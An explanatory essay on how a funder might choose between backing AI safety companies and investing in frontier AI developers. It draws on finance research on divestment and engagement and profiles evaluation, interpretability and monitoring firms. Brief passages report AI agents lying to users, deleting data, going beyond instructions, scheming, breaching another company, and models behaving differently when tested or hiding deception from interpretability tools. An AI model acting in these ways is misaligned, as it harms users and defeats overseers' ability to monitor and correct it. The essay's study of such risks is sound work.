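# Funding AI safety companies or working with high-risk AI developers: how an investor can choose

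## The two routes and who takes them

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and has two offers. One comes from a young company that tests AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The company is raising its first round of outside funding and would take the whole sum. The other offer comes from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer will sell a stake for $10 million and promises regular talks with its managers about safety.

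The funder is invented, but investors and philanthropists who worry about AI do face this choice. The testing company is a safety company, which means its main product is meant to make AI systems safer. Other safety companies sell audits, monitoring of models in use, or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A funder who takes this route pays for a product in the hope that developers, their customers or regulators will use it. Buying the stake in the developer is a form of engagement, which means trying to change a company's conduct through talks, votes, board seats or contracts instead of refusing to deal with it. This route gives the funder a chance to be heard, but the money may also support the work that worries the funder.

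### What the money buys

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. The company receives the buyer's money when it issues new shares, but not when an existing owner sells theirs. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, the offering included both kinds of sale. Existing holders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares on offer, and Anthropic (2026) stated that it would receive none of the proceeds from those. Likewise, a funder who buys shares from a departing employee adds no capital to the developer, and its managers have little reason to feel indebted to the funder.

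Shares usually carry votes, which owners use to elect directors and settle some large questions, such as a merger. A company can issue several classes of share with different voting weights. Suppose that founders hold 10 million shares with ten votes each and outside investors hold 90 million shares with one vote each. The founders own 10 percent of the company but cast 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53 percent. This gives them voting control, meaning enough votes to decide shareholder questions alone. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to power. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10 percent of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but an investor would also need to know the voting rights of each class to work out the founders' voting power.

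The board of directors oversees the company between shareholder meetings. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. An investor with a big enough stake can often negotiate the right to name a director, though that director owes duties to the company, not to the investor. A board observer can attend meetings, learn a good deal and give advice, but has no vote, and the directors can ignore the advice.

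Some developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form protects directors who accept lower profits for the sake of the public purpose. However, it does not specify how much weight directors must give that purpose, and it gives investors who care about safety no extra votes.

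A funder can also influence a developer without owning shares, through a grant or a contract. A grant sometimes comes with conditions, and a very large one may come with a board seat. A contract can oblige the developer to take specific steps, such as admitting an embedded evaluator (an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access to its staff and systems). The promise of regular talks in the funder's second offer is much weaker than such a contract, because managers could keep it by attending every meeting and still change nothing.

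Many investors reach young companies through a venture fund. Its managers raise money from backers, called limited partners, and choose the companies. They later sell the shares and return the proceeds, less a fee and part of the profit. Almost anyone who can wait for a return can be a backer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Intrepid Growth Partners closes $525m AI fund backed by state money*, lists the Singaporean state investor Temasek, the British Business Bank and two Canadian state corporations as backers of a single fund. In *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that mostly AI insiders back a smaller fund, which puts $1 million to $5 million into each early-stage company. Neither is a safety fund. A philanthropist who backs a venture fund also lets its managers decide what counts as safety, and the other backers generally expect a return.

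Whichever means the funder picks, the measure of success is additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without this investor. If the testing company could have raised $6 million of its $10 million elsewhere, the funder has added $4 million, however much it invested. Displacement is the opposite, when the funder takes a place in a round that another investor would have filled. Additional money can also do harm. A test that reveals where an agent fails helps its makers build a more powerful agent as well as a safer one. This is an example of capability spillover, the use of safety work to make AI systems more powerful or to release them sooner.

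### Two senses of "high-risk developer"

People call a frontier developer high-risk because its models may be capable of severe harm, because its safety practices may be weak, or for both reasons. They often don't distinguish between the two.

The best-known comparison of safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition (2026), seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, gathered up to June 3, 2026, and covering 37 indicators in six domains. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, using the American scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six domains. "Existential safety" means preparedness for extreme risks from future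 systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
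| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

Ranking developers by capability would give a funder quite a different list from ranking them by safety practices. Anthropic has the best grade but also some of the most dangerous models. Its Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some runs for under $50. DeepSeek, which got an F, had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade in April 2026, although it released a new one soon afterwards.

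Even the best-graded developers can be high-risk in both senses. The top grade is only a C+, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

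The grades are an imperfect guide for investors because the institute relies mostly on public information and cannot check what companies claim. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a secretive company with decent internal controls would score badly.

Secrecy also matters for engagement. The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest grades, partly because of the method: answering counts as an indicator, and the answers provide evidence for other indicators. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Z.ai answered and scored only a hundredth of a point above Alibaba Cloud, which did not. xAI answered for the previous edition but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh.

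The weakest performers are probably hard to influence for more practical reasons, too. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so it is unclear whom an investor would talk to. DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities a developer considers dangerous and how it will respond to them, so an investor has no written commitment to hold managers to. Mistral's leaders also tend to play down the risk. These companies don't depend on money from safety-minded investors either. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions a $20 billion round at xAI and a $12 billion round that DeepSeek was close to completing in October 2026. The Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI's round and became a minority shareholder.

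This is only suggestive, since a nonprofit's questionnaire is easy to ignore and the same managers might take a call from a large shareholder. The worst performers also have the easiest improvements left to make, such as publishing a framework or a whistleblower policy. Even so, a developer that offers a $10 million investor regular talks probably has safety staff and published policies already. Engagement may therefore be easiest to get where it adds least. The institute's reviewers also warn that at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, leaders' reassurances don't match what the companies do.

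### Who the funders are

Safety venture funds write small cheques early. The listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* describes one that offers each company $100,000 at a valuation capped at $10 million, for a stake of roughly 1 percent. That stake gives the fund almost no formal power, but it can realistically provide the first money, advice, and introductions to larger investors. The fund's founder, Ralston, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety and profit need not be at odds, a view on which his fund's business depends. He concedes that some challenges call for public investment and international cooperation.

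Foundations mostly make grants, and the law often limits them to non-profit work. Their grants can be small beside a developer's budget and still affect how it behaves. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling a little over $1 million. The largest, $500,000, went to a team at the nonprofit FAR.AI, which had earlier shown that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence while refusing the same request made directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests, and Gemini's compliance rate on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from FAR.AI's own funder, and the grant pays for later work, so it was not responsible for that change. It is still an example of outsiders changing a frontier model without owning shares or holding a board seat.

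Wealthy individuals have the most freedom, because they can use several legal vehicles at once. German technology investor Jan Beckers is committing €50 million over three to seven years, or between €7 million and €17 million a year. His foundation may support only non-profit projects, but his family office, the firm that manages his own wealth, can invest in safety companies, according to GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026). Wealthy individuals can also invest in developers. OpenAI has been working with investment banks to raise money from wealthy and retail investors, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Someone who invests through a bank alongside many others is unlikely to be able to negotiate special rights.

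A pension fund invests workers' retirement savings and owes its members a return, so its trustees can seldom give up much profit for safety. It can back venture funds, but a first round in a tiny testing company is usually too small and too risky for it to buy directly. It is better suited to owning shares in listed companies, where it can hold for decades, vote every year, and join other large owners in pressing management. More AI developers are now listed. SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, went public in June 2026, as WGCU noted in *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and Anthropic followed in November.

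Cloud and chip companies differ from other investors because they sell developers the computing power that training requires. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, along with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately around its listing. A supplier of this size could in principle make safety a condition of the next contract. But it also earns more when the developer trains larger models and sells more of them, so it has little reason to ask for a slower pace.

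### Millions against tens of billions

Far less money goes to AI safety. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023 to pay for independent research, amounts to more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. A few large foundations give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, but most of that goes to research and policy work rather than companies. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts $817 million raised by safety companies in 33 deals between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. New Market Pitch sells market reports and counts ordinary AI security firms as safety companies, so the true figure is probably lower. The funding OpenAI announced in February alone was about 135 times that $817 million, and Anthropic's public offering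 came to about $93.5 billion, based on the share count and price that Anthropic (2026) gave when the offering closed.

At the $1.25 trillion valuation of OpenAI's latest round, the funder's $10 million would buy 0.0008 percent of the company. If other investors are waiting to buy the shares, the funder simply takes another buyer's place. The developer raises the same amount either way, and the funder gains only whatever influence comes with being a shareholder.

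Funding rounds do sometimes fall short, however. Nairametrics reports that OpenAI cut its target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion amid doubts about the industry's spending on infrastructure. In a round like that, the $10 million may well be money the developer couldn't have raised elsewhere, in which case it helps the developer grow when the funder hoped to restrain it. The same $10 million would buy a quarter of a testing company worth $30 million before the investment. A stake of that size is usually enough to ask for a board seat, and the company might not get started without the money.

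## What research shows about how investors change companies

Whether the funder's $10 million would change anything depends on how companies respond to their investors. Finance researchers have studied how investors influence a company by making it easier or harder to get capital, and how they try to change its conduct through engagement. None of this research concerns AI companies. Most of it is about pollution and carbon emissions, and most of the companies studied are large and publicly traded.

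People who invest for a cause tend to think their money achieves more than experts believe it does. For *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (2025), Heeb, Kölbel and Weder asked retail investors and academic experts how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The median answer was 10 percent among investors and 2 percent among experts, whose most common answer was zero.

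### Changing a company's access to capital

An investor who sells shares in a harmful company takes no money out of it. The sale affects the company only if the new owners behave differently or the share price falls. A lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer investors, so some projects are no longer worth funding.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how large this effect is. In their model some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares, so the others have to hold more of them and want a higher return for doing so. Slides on the same work by Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give an approximate formula for the extra return that dirty companies must offer, compared with clean ones, because of the boycott:

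extra return ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the return investors expect from shares beyond that of a safe asset, which they set at 6 percent. V is the dirty companies' share of the market by value, 27 percent. γ (gamma) is the share of invested wealth that joins the boycott, 2 percent. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns on clean and dirty shares, 0.93. With these numbers the formula gives

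0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000044

or 0.44 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. For a company that raises $10 billion, this comes to about $440,000 a year.

The effect is tiny mainly because there are few boycotters and clean and dirty shares are highly correlated, so ordinary investors need little inducement to swap one for the other. If the correlation were perfect, the boycott would have no effect. Raising the boycotters' share to 33 percent, the highest estimate from industry groups, raises the effect to 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that boycotters would need to make up over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. They also studied companies that joined or left a well-known index of socially responsible American shares. Joining was associated with a price rise of about a quarter of a percent, which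 is too small to distinguish from chance.

The formula describes trading in listed shares, where there is nearly always another buyer. A private funding round has fewer possible buyers and brings the company new money, so a large investor's refusal could matter more there. Even so, Berk and van Binsbergen expect that refusing to fund profitable projects will have little effect, because other investors will fund them. They expect a larger effect from paying for projects that would lose money on ordinary financial terms, since those would not otherwise happen.

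Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, study investors who compete to own socially valuable companies. A hypothetical example shows why backing the most attractive ones mostly displaces other investors. Two safety companies each need $10 million. The first has a very useful testing product, paying customers and several venture funds waiting to invest. The second has a moderately useful tool and no other offers. An investor who ranks companies by how much good they do will choose the first, but it would have raised the money anyway, so the investment's additionality is close to zero. The second company's benefit is smaller, but all of it depends on this investor's money.

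Green and Roth find that some strategies beat the common ones on both social impact and financial return. This is possible because an investor who avoids the companies that every socially minded fund wants also avoids paying the prices those funds have bid up. They also find that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. A safety company that is profitable enough could presumably grow on ordinary investors' money and leave philanthropic capital for others.

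Displacement can also be an argument for investing. If a high-risk developer will fill its funding round anyway, a careful investor adds nothing to its growth and may take the place of a careless one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has invested in AI developers, has used this argument. It fails if the round would have fallen short without the careful investor's money.

In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp show that a fund can change companies even when profit-seeking money is plentiful. The fund must be free to give up some financial return to reduce harm, and it must compare each investment with what would happen without it. The first condition is hard to meet for safety funds that promise full market returns. Where safety and profit go together, as the founder of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund believes they can, other investors also have a reason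 to invest. Such a fund can still add something by finding good companies before other investors do, but it then depends more on its managers' judgment than on their willingness to accept a lower return.

A higher cost of capital may also change a company for the worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measure how much a company's environmental impact changes when its cost of capital changes, which they call impact elasticity. They find that a lower cost of capital hardly changes green companies, while a higher one makes brown companies (the heavy polluters) considerably more polluting. Investors who move money from brown to green companies can therefore increase pollution.

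Part of the explanation is scale. Suppose a brown company emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and a green one emits 10,000. If the brown company cuts its emissions by 1 percent, it saves 100,000 tonnes, ten times the green company's total emissions. Hartzmark and Shue object that sustainable funds reward percentage cuts and still exclude brown companies that make small but difficult improvements.

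A high-risk developer that ran short of money might likewise cut safety testing first, since testing brings in little revenue. But it would also have less to spend on computing power, which could slow the development of more dangerous models. We can't tell from the pollution data which effect would be larger. The finding about green companies applies even less well to AI safety companies. Green companies have few emissions of their own left to cut, whereas a safety company does good by changing what its customers do, and cheap capital could help it reach more customers.

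### When shareholders can vote for less harm

The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a badly behaved organization, exit and voice. For an investor, exit means selling the shares and voice means voting or talking to managers. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a mathematical model whose result depends heavily on its assumptions.

In the model, each company chooses to be clean or dirty. A dirty company does harm worth *h*, and becoming clean costs it *d*. Everyone knows both numbers, and society gains from the change whenever *h* is larger than *d*. The harm is spread over so many people that no investor feels it personally, so a purely selfish investor would never pay to prevent it.

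Some investors care about others, though perhaps only slightly. In the model, each investor has a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 for how much other people's welfare counts in a decision. An investor with a λ of 0.01 would give up $1 to bring others more than $100 of benefit.

The remaining premises concern ownership and voting. Investors hold small stakes in many companies, shareholders get a binding vote on whether each company becomes clean, and everyone votes as though their own vote will decide the matter. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company then votes for the clean option if

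λ × [h − (1 − s)d] > s × d

The right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss. The left-hand side is the benefit to everyone else minus the other shareholders' losses, all weighted by how much the shareholder cares. As *s* approaches zero, so does the personal loss, and the condition becomes h > d for anyone with a λ above zero. If most shareholders care even slightly, they will vote for exactly the clean-ups that benefit society.

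Broccardo and colleagues give the example of the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste product for $19 million instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. The pollution did an estimated $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million and brought everyone else a net benefit of about $335 million. The family would have preferred to pollute if the weight they gave to other people's welfare relative to their own (λ) was below roughly 0.01. A shareholder with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 would have lost only 19 cents from incineration. The family's role in this example is hypothetical, and the paper gives no evidence that they were involved in the decision.

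Exit does worse than voice in the model because other investors undo much of its effect. If a tenth of investors refuse to hold dirty shares, a company's market value falls by only a tenth of the cost of cleaning up. Sellers also give up the higher returns on dirty shares. If every company faced DuPont's figures, nobody would divest unless some investors had a λ above about 0.04, which is far more concern for others than voting requires. Exit has an advantage where most shareholders care nothing for others, because a committed minority that sells its shares may still get some companies to clean up, while voice achieves nothing. According to the paper, a divestment campaign also attracts more publicity than a vote and can change people's views, but the model leaves out these effects.

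Real shareholders seldom get the binding vote they have in the model. Even among non-binding environmental and social proposals at American companies, only 3 percent won a majority in 2016, though this rose to 20 percent in the first half of 2021. Broccardo and colleagues say voice is not feasible at a privately held company or at one where a single person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook's parent. Founders who expect pressure from shareholders can also give themselves shares with extra votes in advance.

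### What happened when investors asked

Investors usually engage with companies through letters and private meetings, long before any vote. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses the records of one institutional investor, which was among the 100 largest in the world by assets. The records cover 2,152 engagement sequences with 613 listed American companies between 1999 and 2009. Of these sequences, 1,252 were about environmental and social matters and 900 were about corporate governance. The investor used letters, emails, phone calls, meetings and shareholder votes.

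Investors succeeded in 18 percent of the sequences, typically after two or three engagements and about a year and a half. Dimson and colleagues found that success was more likely when the company worried about its reputation and had the capacity to make the change, and that working with other investors helped on environmental and social questions. Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) reports that returns in the year after an engagement began were 2.3 percentage points higher than expected for companies of similar size, and 7.1 points higher when the engagement succeeded.

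These results cannot show how many of the changes the investor caused. An investor with good access to managers often knows what changes a company is already planning, and has good reason to request them and then count them as successes. Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, point out this problem in the earlier studies and avoid it with a randomized experiment.

The researchers worked with a provider of stock market indices, the lists of shares that many funds copy. The provider was due to drop companies from its climate indices if they had not set a science-based target, a plan for cutting emissions that an independent organization checks against the Paris climate agreement. In these indices, 1,227 companies had neither a target nor a commitment to set one. The researchers picked 300 of them at random, and in February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to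 the chair of each board, explaining the rule and asking the company to commit to a target by the end of the year. The other 927 companies faced the same rule but received no letter. After a year, the researchers checked the organization's public register.

| Status after one year | Received the letter (300 companies) | No letter (927 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to a target or had one verified | 21.0% | 15.7% |
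| Committed only | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Had a target verified | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The difference of 5.3 percentage points amounts to about 16 additional companies, or one for every 19 letters. The letter raised a company's chance of committing by a third, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6 to 64 percent. The whole effect came from new commitments, which take little effort to make. Companies that got the letter were no more likely to have verified targets, which take longer to prepare.

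In the experiment, 21 percent of the companies that received a letter did what the index provider asked, but about three-quarters of the companies that complied would have done so anyway. That estimate comes from the companies that received no letter, which makes them the most useful part of the experiment for judging an investor's claims. The equivalent proportion is unknown for the 18 percent success rate in *Active Ownership*, because that study had no randomly chosen comparison group.

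Kölbel and Heeb have since added longer-term results to *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, a working paper first issued in 2024. The letter raised the share of companies with a commitment or target by 6.4 percentage points within two years, and cut reported emissions by about 18 percent after four. The emissions result suggests that an easily made promise can lead to real action, but the cut is surprisingly large. If it is an average over all the companies that got the letter, the extra 6 percent that made commitments could not have produced it alone, even by cutting their emissions to zero. Either the letter also reduced emissions at companies that would have committed anyway, or some of the difference comes from chance or changes in reporting.

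It is also unclear why the threat worked. By Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, losing a place in a climate index should cost a company almost nothing, and Heeb and Kölbel detected no effect on the companies' value. Perhaps the chairs cared about their companies' reputations, or hadn't known about the rule. Heeb and Kölbel conclude that exit and voice work better together, since a company can respond only to a threat it knows about. They caution against extending the result to expensive requests, letters from less senior people, or investors with no credible threat to leave.

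### How much of this applies to AI companies

Capital is usually plentiful for the leading frontier developers, so one investor's decision to join or refuse matters mainly when a round might fall short. Young safety companies vary in how easily they can raise money, so a funder should ask each one who else has offered money, how much and on what terms. Funding a company that cannot name another serious investor may have high additionality, though other investors may have had good reasons to decline.

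Founder control makes voice, meaning shareholder voting and engagement, less effective at several AI companies. In the model from *Exit versus Voice*, voice works if most shareholders care even slightly about a company's effects on society. When founders hold most of the votes, only their preferences count, and they usually have much more to lose than a diversified shareholder. If delaying a model by three months reduces a developer's value by $2 billion, a founder with 5 percent of the company loses $100 million, while a saver whose pension fund holds a tiny stake loses perhaps a few dollars. But founders may care more about safety than their investors do, in which case their control protects cautious decisions from shareholders who want faster growth.

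The assumption that everyone knows *h* and *d* is harder to defend for AI. Researchers could estimate both the damage from DuPont's waste and the cost of an incinerator. But there is no agreed estimate of the harm from releasing a particular AI model, and the developer knows far more about the model than its shareholders do. Two investors who care equally about other people could therefore vote in opposite ways on whether to delay a release.

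Engagement looks most promising when investors ask for something specific and easy to do. The closest equivalents to a climate commitment would be publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. Delaying a model is a much bigger sacrifice, because the developer loses revenue and may lose its lead over competitors. Neither the experiment nor *Active Ownership* gives a success rate for requests comparable to a delay. Developers can also withdraw easy promises once they become hard to keep, and several have weakened their pledges to pause development. The fall in emissions after the climate letters is some evidence that companies do follow through.

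Measuring success would be harder, too. The climate researchers could look up each company in a public register that the index provider did not control. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but outsiders can rarely see whether a shareholder's concern delayed a release or changed a test. An investor that counts its own successes will run into the bias Heeb and Kölbel describe. It can reduce this bias by writing down, before the first meeting, what it will ask for, the deadline, and how likely the change would be without its involvement. It can also watch what happens at developers it has not approached.

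There are too few frontier developers to test investors' influence with a proper experiment. If a letter to all nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* had the same effect as the climate letter, it would change about 0.5 companies on average. To show that it made a difference, an investor would therefore have to rely on dated requests, internal documents and accounts from people who took part in the decision.

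## Choosing and funding a safety company

The funder's first offer comes from a company that tests AI agents. Other safety companies sell different products, some of which have little to do with severe harm. Before judging a company, a funder should find out what it sells, who pays for it and which risk it reduces.

### What safety companies sell

Model evaluation companies test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often by attacking them (red-teaming). Gray Swan, founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, sells such tests to frontier developers and large businesses. Gray Swan (2026) counts 11 recent system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) that cite its work, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Gray Swan's tests reduce the risk that a developer releases a model whose safeguards criminals can easily bypass, but the developer decides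 how to respond to a bad result.

Goodfire sells an interpretability platform to teams that train or study models, and its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. The platform addresses the risk that a model has a harmful tendency that ordinary tests miss.

Apollo Research sells a monitoring product called Watcher to security teams and engineers who use coding agents. It watches the agents as they write and run software. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes failures that include agents lying to their users, deleting data or going far beyond their instructions. The company's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) adds scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. The company also publishes its findings so that frontier developers can improve their own monitors.

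Guardrails for business users check a model's inputs and outputs against rules the customer sets. White Circle, whose customers include digital banks, says its product can stop a model from leaking customer data or an agent from deleting files when given a malicious instruction. WitnessAI sells similar controls to large companies.

Audit and assurance firms check a system against a standard and report whether it passes. DNV, a Norwegian company with a long history in safety-critical industries, does this for industrial operators, who want to know that an AI system won't fail where failure could injure people. Insurers also promise to pay for losses. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards for AI risks and sells insurance to businesses that make or use agents. Customers with better safeguards can get better terms, which gives them a reason to improve. This works less well for the largest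 disasters, because an insurer can't pay out more than it has.

Hardware verification concerns the machines that AI runs on. TamperSec is developing a box that fits around existing servers, detects tiny physical changes and deletes a secret key if someone tampers with them. Without the key, a server can no longer prove that it is genuine. The likely buyers are data center operators, who want to prevent theft of valuable models, and governments, which could use the boxes to check that other countries are complying with an agreement on AI.

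### Four tests

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says a commercial safety product should speed up safety work in particular and remain useful as AI becomes more powerful. Improving the product for customers should also make frontier AI safer. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can do safety research projects that would take an expert six months or more. Hobbhahn sells such a product himself, but he openly discusses how his argument could fail. A funder can use his three conditions as tests and add a fourth about other investors.

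**Which severe failure does the product prevent?** A good answer describes a chain of events and where the product breaks it. A company that can say only that it makes AI trustworthy has not answered the question. In one such chain, an agent working inside an AI developer tries to switch off the controls on it, a monitor flags the attempt, and an engineer shuts the agent down.

The answer must also hold for future models. Hobbhahn expects them to be scaled-up versions of current ones, and he accepts that anyone who disagrees should reject most of his case. Some products depend on this assumption less than others. Limits on which files an agent can open should work for almost any model, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning becomes useless if later models stop reasoning in readable text.

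**Who would use it at a frontier developer?** The company should be able to name a team there, because some severe failures start before any customer has the model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Guardrails at a customer such as a bank could not have stopped that breach.

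Landes and Mawby (2026) argue in *AI Safety Needs Startups* that it is a mistake to concentrate on developers. They compare AI safety to payment fraud, which banks could in principle stop alone but is often easier to catch elsewhere in the payment system. They point out that most AI use takes place outside the developers, and that a request passes through several other services on its way to a model. This is a good argument for products that prevent misuse or accidents among customers, but it doesn't apply to a model that goes wrong in training or internal testing.

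**Would ordinary investors fund it anyway?** When Apollo raised its first round as a company, investors offered more money than it wanted, according to Apollo Research (2026), so one more investor would only have replaced another. Landes and Mawby respond to such doubts by arguing that markets can leave profitable gaps open for years. For example, people had been paying online since the 1990s, but the payments company Stripe only appeared in 2010. They add that getting a safety product to market even six months earlier could matter a great deal. But this argument applies mainly to founders. A founder can take credit for much of what a company does if nobody else would have started it, but the tenth investor in its funding round can take very little.

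**Does the company also speed up AI capabilities?** Tools that automate safety research are a concern because they could automate other AI research too. One founder in a startup program run by Catalyze Impact planned to keep part of such a tool private, both to prevent misuse and to keep competitors from copying it. A reader commenting on *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* argues that very few startups harm the world, and that those that do are usually trying to build extremely powerful AI or use AI to speed up AI research.

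Another reader, commenting on *AI Safety Needs Startups*, makes a much broader objection, which is that AI's mistakes slow its spread, so fixing them lets developers race harder. Someone replied that developers race for money and national security and would do so anyway. That is probably right about their motives, but a product that makes AI more reliable will still help developers sell more of it, so the funder should count this as a drawback.

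A rough formula shows how the answers fit together:

value of the investment = A × (P × U − C)

P is the harm the product would prevent if the right people used it, U is the chance that they will, C is the harm from faster capabilities, and A is the share of the company's work that would not happen without this investor. Suppose a well-known company has P = 100, U = 0.6 and C = 10, but so many other investors want to fund it that A is only 0.05. The investment is worth 0.05 × (100 × 0.6 − 10) = 2.5. A little-known company with P = 40, U = 0.4, C = 2 and A = 0.7 gives 0.7 × (40 × 0.4 − 2) = 9.8, almost four times as much.

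The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure these quantities precisely. But the formula shows that if C is larger than P × U, the company does more harm than good, and an investor who funds it does more harm if nobody else would have.

### Goodfire and WitnessAI compared

Goodfire and WitnessAI both raised large rounds in early 2026. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. WitnessAI raised $58 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* (2026), which was based on information from WitnessAI.

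Goodfire's work could plausibly help with severe failures. A model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested, and a tool that shows what the model is computing could reveal this. In June 2026, Goodfire published research on identifying whether a model has detected a test. However, the results it highlighted when it raised the money were halving the rate at which a language model made things up and finding new biological signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a medical model. These are real achievements, but they don't show that interpretability can catch a dangerous model.

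OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists Goodfire among four outside assessors. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, examining models during training, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for their findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. That makes it weaker as outside oversight, but the findings will reach people who can change the model.

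Ordinary investors clearly want to fund Goodfire, whose backers include Lightspeed Venture Partners, Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* suggests that the company's valuation has risen a lot since February. At the February valuation, the funder's $10 million would buy about 0.8 percent of Goodfire, and it would matter little to the company who supplied the money. The same sum might have made a real difference in August 2024, when Goodfire raised only $7 million in its first round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*.

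Goodfire is most controversial on the capabilities test. It wants to use interpretability to train models as well as to inspect them, so that developers can control more precisely what a model learns. Better control could make models safer, but it could also make them more useful and quicker to improve. Critics also worry that this kind of training will make interpretability unreliable as an independent check. If a tool detects signs of deception and the developer trains the model until they disappear, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to deceive them in a way the tool can't detect.

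WitnessAI does less to prevent severe failures. It helps companies see and control how their staff and agents use AI, which mainly prevents leaks and other ordinary security problems. Such oversight could become more important as businesses give agents control over money or machinery. A frontier developer might buy the product for its own offices, as any large company might, but the product has no obvious use in training or testing a new model.

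WitnessAI also attracts ordinary investors. The venture arms of Qualcomm and Samsung joined its funding round, and the company reported that its recurring revenue had grown more than 500 percent in a year. It does less than Goodfire to advance AI capabilities because it doesn't improve the models themselves, though it does help developers sell them. Ashton Kutcher, the actor whose firm Sound Ventures led the round, said that doubt about AI was the main barrier to its use in business. Sound Ventures was also an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gains if WitnessAI removes that doubt.

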